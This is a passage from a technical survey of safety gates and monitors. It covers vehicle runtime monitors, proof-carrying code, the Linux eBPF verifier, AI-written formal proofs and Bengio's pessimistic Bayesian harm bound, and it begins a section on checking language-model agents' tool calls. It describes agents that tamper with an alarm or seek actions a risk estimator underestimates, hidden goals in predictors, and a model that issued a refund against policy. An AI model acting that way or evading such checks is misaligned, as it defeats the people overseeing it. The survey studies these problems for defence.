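In traffic, a car's monitor also has to predict what other people will do. Set-based verification computes the region that each road user could occupy at each moment over the next few seconds, and accepts a plan only if the car's fallback manoeuvre stays clear of all these regions. The car repeats this as it drives, since the regions are useful only for a short time. Mehmood and colleagues mention a less restrictive variant, in which the car plans around the most likely paths of others but always keeps an emergency manoeuvre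 ready.

The size of each region depends on what the designer assumes. A pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s can be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds. If the pedestrian may sprint at 8 m/s, the radius is 24 metres, which covers the width of most streets. A monitor that allowed for this would stop the car whenever somebody stood on the pavement nearby. If any oncoming driver may swerve across the centre line, a two-lane road has no safe set, because even a stationary car can be hit.

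Designers therefore assume that other people follow certain rules, such as keeping to their lanes, stopping at red lights and staying near the speed limit. The guarantee holds only when people follow these rules. Suppose the car follows another, both travelling at 20 m/s, and its designers assume that the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s². The car ahead then needs at least 25 metres to stop. If the follower can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 43.2 metres to carry out an accelerating command and then stop, so the monitor requires a gap of at least 18.2 metres. But if the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, a follower at that minimum gap runs into it at about 16 m/s, or 57 km/h.

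A monitor can detect such violations and enlarge the region for anyone who breaks a rule. This helps when a driver has been speeding for the last ten seconds, but not when the first violation is a swerve into the car's path half a second before the crash.

A car's location can also rule out a fallback. Stopping is safe at the roadside but not on a railway crossing, so the monitor has to check where the car would come to rest. It should let the car enter the crossing only if there is room on the far side. If traffic fills that space after the car has entered, the car may have no safe manoeuvre left, and the monitor can then only choose the least harmful one.

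A monitor that prevents every crash still enforces only what is in its specification. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach a goal before running out of fuel. They corrupted the high-level commands, for example so that a car skipped a checkpoint. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor. A second monitor also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission. It raised the success rate to 73% and cut the share of runs in which a car entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%. Its fallback was to slow down and keep to the lane, which prevents a crash but doesn't always bring a car back to a checkpoint it has missed.

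## Proofs checked before a program or controller runs

The monitors in the previous section check each command while the vehicle is moving. When an agent proposes a program, a gate can sometimes check the whole program once, before it starts. To do this, the gate needs a formal proof that every possible run of the program meets the specification. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps small enough for a computer to check one by one. Testing can't replace a proof because a program that takes just two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a billion tests a second would cover only 3 × 10¹⁸ of them in a century.

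In terms of the bound B(s, a), the disturbance set contains every input, and a run that breaks the specification has a loss of 1. The proof shows that the maximum loss is 0. Like the other bounds, this one applies to a model, in this case a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does.

### Programs that carry their own proof

An operating system's kernel, the core part with access to all of the machine's memory, can work faster if it runs small programs supplied by users, such as filters that pick out certain network packets. But a faulty filter could overwrite any of that memory. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code, in which the kernel publishes a safety policy and the program's author attaches a proof that the program complies with it. The kernel checks the proof and then runs the program at full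 speed with no further checks.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table entry for each user, made up of a tag and a data word. The user's program may read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag isn't zero. A program for this policy could have four steps:

1. Load the tag.
2. If the tag is zero, go to step 4.
3. Write a new value to the data word.
4. Stop.

The kernel works backwards from the end and collects what each step needs. Step 3 needs permission to write to the data word. Because of step 2, it needs that permission only when the tag isn't zero. Step 1 needs permission to read the tag. The result is

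the tag is readable, and if the tag ≠ 0, the data word is writable

which the policy grants, so the proof is very short. Without step 2, the program would need permission to write whatever the tag was. The policy doesn't grant that, so no valid proof exists.

The kernel derives the condition to be proved from the code it has received, so the author can't attach a proof of something easier. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that tampering with the code or the proof will usually make the check fail. If the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. The kernel's owner has to trust only the policy and a simple checker.

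Loops show why finding a proof is harder than checking one. Suppose a program sets i to 0 and then, while i is below 16, reads element i of an array and adds 1 to i. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. "i is between 0 and 16" works because it's true at the start, and if it's true at the start of one round, it's still true after i goes up by 1. These two short checks cover every round. But somebody has to think of the invariant, and no method can find a suitable one for every program. Necula's system requires the program's author to supply it.

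The packet filters that Necula and Lee tested had no loops, and a program generated all their proofs automatically. The kernel checked each proof once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran faster than filters made safe by the other methods in the comparison. Necula and Lee still considered automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

### Range analysis and the Linux verifier

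Range analysis is a simple way for a gate to find a proof on its own. The gate follows the program without running it and records the lowest and highest value that each variable could have. Suppose a program reads a number i from a network packet and uses it to pick an element from an array of 16, numbered 0 to 15:

| Number used to pick the element | Range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| i, straight from one byte of the packet | 0 to 255 | Reject |
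| i, after a test that i is below 16 | 0 to 15 | Allow |
| i + 1, after the same test | 1 to 16 | Reject |
| The last four bits of i + 1 | 0 to 15 | Allow |
| i + (15 − i), after the same test | 0 to 30 | Reject |

The third row is a real error because the program reads past the end of the array when i is 15. The last row is harmless because i and 15 − i always add up to 15, but the conservative analysis records only that each lies between 0 and 15, not how they are related.

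Linux uses this kind of reasoning for eBPF, a system for loading small programs into its kernel, often to filter or monitor network traffic. Its verifier builds the proof itself, whereas Necula's kernel required the program's author to supply one. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes how the verifier checks every path through the program one instruction at a time, for example to confirm that each pointer into a packet stays within the packet. The verifier rejects the program at the first instruction it can't prove safe.

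The number of paths can double with every yes-or-no test, so 20 tests in a row can produce about a million. The verifier skips paths that lead to situations it has already covered, but it stops after a fixed amount of work. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) reports that the developers of BMC, a cache that runs in the kernel, had to split their code into seven programs to stay under the limit. The paper also identifies 72 cases in three popular eBPF projects where developers changed their code because the verifier had rejected a safe program. These cases were selected because developers had trouble with the verifier, so they don't show how often it is wrong.

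Some rejections depend on the compiler, the tool that translates source code into instructions. The paper on verifier rejections gives a small, correct program that adds 1 to a number and keeps the last bit. When the program is compiled without optimisation, the verifier rejects it after treating an address as an ordinary number. The error message shows only where the verifier stopped, so the developer has to work out which proof was missing and where in the program it was lost.

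An error in the verifier's arithmetic is more dangerous. In 2020 Linux developers fixed a flaw that gave wrong ranges for some 32-bit operations, which let a program pass the check and still read and write memory that didn't belong to it. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a 2025 report of ranges that violated the verifier's internal consistency rules. It also cites *Prove It to the Kernel*, which divides the work as Necula proposed. When the verifier's range is too wide, software outside the kernel looks for a proof of a narrower one, and the kernel only checks the proof.

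### Checking that a vehicle still fits the model

A car on a wet road may deviate from the equations that model it much more than a processor deviates from its instruction manual. KeYmaera X, a proof tool for physical systems controlled by software, can prove that a car never hits an obstacle if its brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s². The proof does not cover a car with weaker brakes. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed ModelPlex to detect such mismatches. It uses the proved model to derive a formula that holds only if the model allows the change between successive measurements. As long as the formula holds, the proof applies to the real car.

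The car from the previous section travels at 20 m/s and can brake at between 5 and 8 m/s². After a tenth of a second of braking, the model allows speeds from 19.2 to 19.5 m/s. If the car is instead doing 19.7 m/s, it has slowed at only 3 m/s², perhaps because of ice, and the monitor raises the alarm.

The alarm may not prevent a crash, because the fallback is to brake and the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. Under the model, a car travelling at 19.7 m/s stops within 39 metres, but a car that slows at only 3 m/s² needs 65 metres.

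Sensor errors also delay the alarm. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.2 m/s, the monitor must accept anything from 18.8 to 19.9 m/s after a tenth of a second, so 19.7 passes. With readings half a second apart, the difference is large enough to detect. Researchers dispute how much of the physical world such models can cover, but a sensor can at least check the model's prediction for braking.

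### Output ranges of neural networks

If the controller is a neural network, a program can work out the range of its outputs much as the Linux verifier does for i. For example, a network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The sum of the two outputs is the steering angle, which must never exceed 1.5 degrees.

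Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so range analysis gives a sum between 0 and 2 and can't prove the limit. But the two neurons are never active together. If the program treats negative and positive x as separate cases, one neuron is 0 in each case, so the sum is at most 1, which proves the limit.

Splitting into cases can always give an exact answer for networks of this kind, but 50 neurons that could each be on or off give about 10¹⁵ cases. Verification tools therefore enclose each neuron's output between straight lines, which preserves some of the relationships between neurons' values, and split only where the bound is too loose. Early work in 2017 addressed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025, can handle some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters (the adjustable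 numbers in a network), but large language models have many thousands of times more.

The difficulty of a proof depends on how much the input may vary, as well as on the network's parameter count. A typical proof for an image network shows that it gives the same label to one photograph and to every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The label may still be wrong, and each new photograph needs its own proof. Nobody can define a pedestrian as a range of pixel values, so the claim that a car's camera system recognises every pedestrian can't be stated precisely enough to prove. Input ranges were easier to specify for the ACAS Xu networks, whose five inputs are distances, angles and speeds.

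### Proofs written by AI

Finding proofs took so much work that for decades only a few critical programs were formally verified. The best-known is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 435 lines of verified code per person per year.

Language models have sharply reduced the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that they suit this task because a small checking program rejects invalid proofs and the model tries again, so it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense. This arrangement is the same as Necula's, except that the untrusted author is an AI.

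In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the starting point is a set of existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that no data of the permitted size could make them crash. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and a proof checker called Rocq verified the results. The scope is precise:

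| Inside the proofs | Outside the proofs |
|---|---|
| 239 fuzz-test entry points | Other ways of calling the libraries |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check written into the code) | Wrong results that trigger no assertion |
| Programs with a single thread and all their code in one file | Several threads at once, or code loaded from other files |
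| A model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Faults in real hardware, and other processors |

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could have covered them all. But a document-reading library that returned an empty page for every document could pass if the fuzz test contained no assertion about the page.

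The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), so people have to rely on the checker. While searching for proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

OpenNET also describes a related experiment in which Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. To see whether the description matched the standard version of Python, the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. The proof couldn't have revealed any of them, because it compared the interpreter only with the description.

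Other groups soon reported similar work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are more common than RISC-V processors but harder to model. Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers the compiled program, so an error in the compiler can't invalidate it. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presented 6.5 million lines of proof about the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. The proof checker wouldn't detect an error in those lines, which could make a valid proof worthless.

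### Undecidability

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove a limit that Henry Rice proved in 1953. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes the customer table. If one could, it could also determine whether any program X that can't touch the table ever finishes. We could write a new program that runs X and then deletes the table. The new program deletes the table exactly when X finishes, so checking it would show whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every X.

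*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) builds on Rice's theorem to argue that no verifier for general AI can be sound (it never passes an unsafe system), complete (it passes every safe one) and tractable (it answers in a reasonable time) all at once. According to the paper, this limit still holds if the AI is restricted to finite hardware. An exhaustive search can in principle determine whether one fixed machine is safe, but it may take impossibly long, as with the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions in chess. No algorithm can do this for all possible finite machines.

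Rice's theorem doesn't forbid a gate that gives up completeness and rejects whatever it can't prove safe. Linux routinely checks eBPF programs this way. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that proof-carrying code keeps the check fast, but objects that the AI then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

How much a rejection matters depends on who writes the program. Rejecting "run X, then delete the table" does almost no harm, because hardly anyone needs such a program. A programmer who knows the gate's rules can write code that is easy to prove, or add a test like "i is below 16" to supply a fact the proof is missing. The developers in the 72 eBPF cases found workarounds, although some were ugly.

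The paper's second argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Here, too, a gate can keep the old version running until it has a proof for the new one, as the Black-Box Simplex monitor keeps its saved plan. Every version that runs has then passed the check, provided that the system can't alter the gate or the specification. But the gate will also refuse some useful improvements, perhaps most of them.

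Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any verifier which observes a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs can pass a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This result is a good reason to distrust tests, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code. Range analysis, for example, covers every value of i without running the program.

Requiring a proof of safety works much less well for the agent itself. Nobody has proved that a large language model is safe, or formally stated what such a proof would have to show, so a gate that required one would reject every agent built on such a model. The gate can instead require proofs about individual actions. If an agent writes a short script to tidy up a folder, the gate can realistically require a proof that the script changes no files outside that folder. Later work applies formal rules to an agent's tool calls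 in a similar way. But if the agent tries to send an email, there is no formal statement of "this email does no harm" to prove, and refusing every email would make the agent useless for much of its work.

### Meeting the specification and doing no harm

The range table includes a small example of the problem. A program that uses the last four bits of i + 1 as the index always stays inside the array, so the gate allows it. But when i is 15, those bits are all zero, and the program reads element 0. If the array holds the prices of 16 products, one customer pays the wrong price. A stricter specification would catch this error only if its author had thought to rule it out.

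In *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right model. For a gate, it also matters who writes the specification. An agent that chooses its own can pick one that is easy to satisfy and still produce a valid proof. In Necula's design, the receiver sets the policy. In AlphaProof Code, an agent drafts the specifications under human guidance, and the agents that write the proofs have to prove the approved version.

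Even a good specification covers only the effects it mentions. The Signal proofs concern who can read a message and whether it came from its apparent sender. If an agent uses the app to send a customer list to the wrong person, the encryption will work as proved, and that person will be able to read the list.

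## Bounds on the probability of harm when the world model is uncertain

Each proof in the previous section relies on a single model. That is reasonable for a processor, because its maker publishes what every instruction does. Nobody publishes such a description of a power grid or a city, and several models may fit the same records. A gate can keep all of these models and calculate the probability that an action causes harm under each. This gives a bound on the probability of harm instead of its size.

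### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed that powerful AI systems should affect the world only through a gate with a quantitative guarantee. They argue that testing alone is too weak to provide this guarantee, since OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release and users still got around its safety measures within a day. The paper compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

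The proposal has three components. Suppose an agent that manages a power grid wants to switch off a line for repairs:

| Component | What it must deliver for this action |
|---|---|
| World model | The states the grid could be in afterwards, with probabilities or ranges |
| Specification | The unacceptable states and how likely they may be, such as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hospital loses power |
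| Verifier | An upper bound on that chance under the world model, such as 1 in 50,000, with evidence that the gate can check |

The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a simulator that nobody can interpret to one that provably follows from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels give a strong guarantee, and the lowest of those three at least measures how many cases it leaves unchecked.

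People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This is another disturbance set, and it has the same problem as in the sprinting pedestrian example, because a set wide enough to cover what people might actually do may leave the agent with no permitted action.

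### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a verifier for a gate that learns its world model from data. Probabilistic shields usually start from a known model, but this method starts from a list of candidate models, which the paper calls theories.

The paper compares the theories to a committee of experts whose views all fit the data equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that expert, whereas the highest estimate of harm from any member is always at least as high as the right expert's.

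In practice some theories fit the data better than others. Each theory starts with a prior, the probability it has before any data. The gate multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed data under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new figure is the theory's posterior. For each proposed action, the gate then does the following:

1. Sort the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest.
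2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Calculate the probability that the action causes harm under each theory on the shortened list.
4. Refuse the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit C.

The designer chooses α between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more theories. Proposition 4.5 of the paper gives the guarantee. Let p be the prior of the true theory. If α < δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

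P(harm | true theory, data) ≤ the maximum, over every theory τ still on the list, of P(harm | τ, data)

Three assumptions matter most:

- The true theory is on the original list, with a prior above zero.
- The list is finite, or at least someone could number its entries one by one.
- The gate calculates the posteriors and the probabilities of harm exactly.

The observations don't have to be independent, so the guarantee still holds when the agent's own choices affect what it sees.

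The proof works like a result about gambling. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. If the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its posterior behaves like the gambler's money, because it doesn't rise on average. So the true theory's posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. If α is smaller than a twentieth of that prior, the true theory stays on the list throughout with at least 95% probability. As long as it is on the list, the maximum is at least the true risk.

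The paper also proves a simpler version for independent observations. After enough data, the gate can use just the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

### An example with three theories

Suppose an agent installs software updates for an online shop, and an update sometimes breaks the checkout. The gate's limit is a 5% chance of a broken checkout, and α is 0.01. The gate has three theories about how often updates fail:

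| | Before any data | After 10 updates without a failure | After 50 updates without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of "1% fail" | 50% | 81.0% | 99.5% |
| Posterior of "10% fail" | 30% | 18.7% | 0.5% |
| Posterior of "40% fail" | 20% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| Average risk over all three | 11.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Highest risk on the shortened list | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| Decision | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

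After ten good updates, a gate that used the average would allow the next one. The pessimistic gate blocks it because the theory that predicts a 10% chance of harm is still plausible. That theory stops being plausible after 43 good updates. The smallest prior is 0.2, and 5% of that is 0.01, so the bound holds with at least 95% probability whichever theory is true.

Since the gate blocks the agent's first updates, someone else has to install them. Bengio and colleagues mention that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might make such a gate less restrictive.

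Now suppose that updates always fail on the last day of the month, when a backup locks the database. None of the three theories allows for this. If all 50 good updates took place on other days, the gate calculates a 1% risk for an update on the last day, when the true risk is 100%.

More data may not reveal that the true model is missing from the list of candidates. In one of the paper's examples, a fair coin generates the data, but the list contains only a coin biased towards heads and another equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

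The shop could add a fourth theory, in which 1% of updates fail on ordinary days and all fail on the last day of the month. It fits the 50 good updates exactly as well as the first theory, so it stays on the list and the gate correctly blocks the update. But someone could write a similar theory about Fridays, or about updates larger than a gigabyte. Unless the records include updates of those kinds, these theories stay on the list too, and each one can make the gate block harmless updates. Bengio and colleagues name this overcaution first among their open problems.

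A longer list of theories also requires a smaller α. With a million equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 1 in 20 million. A theory with a posterior of 1 in 10 million can then block an action on its own.

The same mechanism offers some protection against tampering. Suppose the shop has an alarm that records every checkout failure, and the agent could switch it off. While the alarm works, the theories "the checkout failed" and "the alarm recorded a failure" fit the data equally well, so more data can't separate them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the list. If switching off the alarm counts as harm under the first theory, the gate can block the agent's first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would favour the wrong theory.

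### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is one of the gate's theories.

If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about equal to the average reward that the best arm typically offers, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the gate refuses every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared gates with different values of α and different limits on risk.

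With α close to 0, the gate refused almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward even with a loose limit. With α close to 1, it rarely refused an arm, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but with a limit of 0.1, early explosions began to reduce it. At intermediate values of α, the gate did about as well as a simpler one that used the average risk over all theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

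So pessimism had no clear advantage over averaging except at settings that prevented most of the useful work. The proposition doesn't cover the larger values of α either. Each theory has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and the proposition guarantees nothing for α above 0.001. In a separate test without a gate, the bound for large α was often higher than the true risk, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. When an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, the bound was usually too low.

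The test was also much easier than a real application, because the true theory was always on the list and the list was short enough to calculate every theory's posterior.

### How risk accumulates

Even a gate that knew the true theory had many deaths when it allowed a risk of 0.1 per step. If every action carries that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁵ ≈ 0.93

As with the robot on the icy path, a limit that sounds strict for one action can be very loose for a long task:

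| Risk at each step | Chance of harm within 25 steps | Chance of harm within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 22% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 9.5% |

To keep the total chance of harm within a limit, the gate can add up the bounds for all the actions it has allowed. The chance of at least one harm can't exceed that sum, even if the harms have a common cause. To keep that chance within 10% over 25 steps, the gate could allow up to 0.4% at each step.

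The δ in Proposition 4.5 doesn't build up in this way, because it covers the whole run. With a δ of 5% and 25 steps at 0.4% each, the total chance of harm is at most 15%.

Errors in the world model accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least 0.999ⁿ, which is only about 37% for 1,000 steps. They suggest letting an AI system run for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier, but the risks still add up over a year of consecutive periods.

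### Estimating harm with a neural network

No computer can calculate exact posteriors for every theory about a business or a city, so a practical gate would have to estimate them, probably with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

Yoshua Bengio has since worked on this problem at LawZero, a non-profit he co-leads. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts the consequences of another system's actions but has no goals of its own. As a gate, it would refuse any action whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In the proposal, the gate can also refuse an action solely because the Scientist AI rates the situation as practically impossible, since an estimate of harm in such a situation means very little.

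The next step was an argument that the predictor itself would not secretly work against its users. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a training process that never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. The training data also separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. To cause serious harm, such a predictor would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper's main result is

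probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training error. C_bad is the most that training can multiply this share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

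The gate in this design refuses an action if taking it raises the odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with doing nothing. This helps when refusing is itself dangerous. But because the test is relative, it treats a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million about the same as a rise from 1% to 2%.

Proposition 4.5 is still needed alongside the 2026 result, which concerns hidden goals in the predictor and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or mistakes caused by missing data. The predictor is also meant to estimate the posterior probability of harm, which is an average over theories. In the shop example, that average is 2.8% after ten updates, which is within a 5% limit, while the most pessimistic plausible theory gives 10%. And if the data contain no sign that updates fail at the end of the month, even a predictor without hidden goals may miss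 that risk.

### Objections to guarantees about the physical world

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough model of the physical world. The fullest reply is *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 proposal. It quotes the critic Andrew Dickson, who points out that engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander but had no proof about the landing itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

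Two of the objections are to requirements the proposal doesn't make. Hatfield-Dodds says that large neural networks are too complicated to verify, but the proposal requires a guarantee about an action, not about the network that suggested it. Dickson objects to promises of a 0% failure rate, but the proposal also accepts an upper bound such as 1%.

According to the reply, a model can be true without being exact. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Similarly, a program wouldn't need to simulate a human body to show that a virus can't infect people. It could check whether any of the virus's proteins might get it into a human cell and reject the virus if so, although this would also block some useful gene therapies.

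This answers the demand for a complete model, but someone still has to show that the simpler model leaves out nothing dangerous. The reply's examples don't show this. One is a table-tennis robot that trained in a simulation with a simplified model of the rubber on its bat, and the reply acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. The virus test would miss a DNA sequence that makes bacteria produce a toxin.

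Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. However, a model can be good enough for an attacker, who needs only one plan that works, and still be useless for a gate, which needs a bound for every action it allows.

**Poor initial data.** Dickson argues that even a perfect model needs detailed measurements of the starting state. The reply is that the model can start from ranges of values. Ranges work well if errors stay small, as with the car whose speed reading might be off by 0.5 m/s. In a chaotic system, an error of one millimetre that doubles every hour grows to about 17 kilometres in a day, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Because of this limit, the reply recommends the approach for well-understood domains without chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains.

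Dickson doesn't expect a proof that a chatbot will never misinform anyone, and the reply agrees that this method can't make chatbots safe. The reply also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do. For other uses, it suggests listing the states to avoid in each setting, or requiring only that a backup controller can still recover, as in the Black-Box Simplex Architecture. But a designer can't define recovery without deciding which states are unacceptable. Both options therefore help with vehicles and machines, where people largely agree on those states, but do little for harms that nobody has listed.

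A narrower specification can make a guarantee feasible, as the dispute over DNA synthesis shows. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers in a comment on the reply that a safety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would only have to refuse everything else, which is much easier to prove. However, the paper also describes an AI that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence is below a bound, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to that.

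A list of forbidden items would be weaker than a list of approved ones. For computer programs, *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite list of forbidden programs can block every dangerous one, because there are infinitely many. A list of approved programs can be safe, but it blocks every new program until someone has reviewed it.

Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. In another comment, he complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that it is important. This is the strongest of the objections, because the reply's exclusions cover much of what language-model agents do. He also says that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is wrong for any guarantee that depends on a model, since a monitor can detect when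 the model no longer fits. He calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had set out to provide one. Its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by David Dalrymple, published its original plan in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks these guarantees.

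In November 2025 the programme was about to select a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow, but Dalrymple stopped the selection. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the necessary abilities would probably soon arrive without ARIA's help. He instead broadened the programme's other main project, a set of tools for mathematical modelling and proof. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

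A new plan followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, the programme's director, writes that £18 million meant for AI training had moved to the tools. She says the plan changed because of the pace of AI progress and because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. It is due to end in late 2027.

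Neither reason is that guarantees about the physical world had proved impossible. But the programme now starts with software, where models are most accurate, so its first results will provide little evidence about whether Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right. A better test would be one of the plan's later applications, such as an automated controller for an energy or transport system with a certified monitor and backup.

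## Checks on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model produces only text, so an agent built on one needs other software to act for it. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that pays a refund. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and arguments, such as the order number and the account to pay. A program called the runtime finds the call in the model's output, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Nothing outside the model changes until the runtime runs the tool, so a gate between the runtime and the tools can check every action before it happens, provided the agent has no other way to reach the tools.

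### A refund request, step by step

Suppose an online shop's policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested agents on this policy with a simulated customer who had paid by credit card but insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, tried to pay the PayPal account, although its instructions included the policy. A gate can handle that call in four steps:

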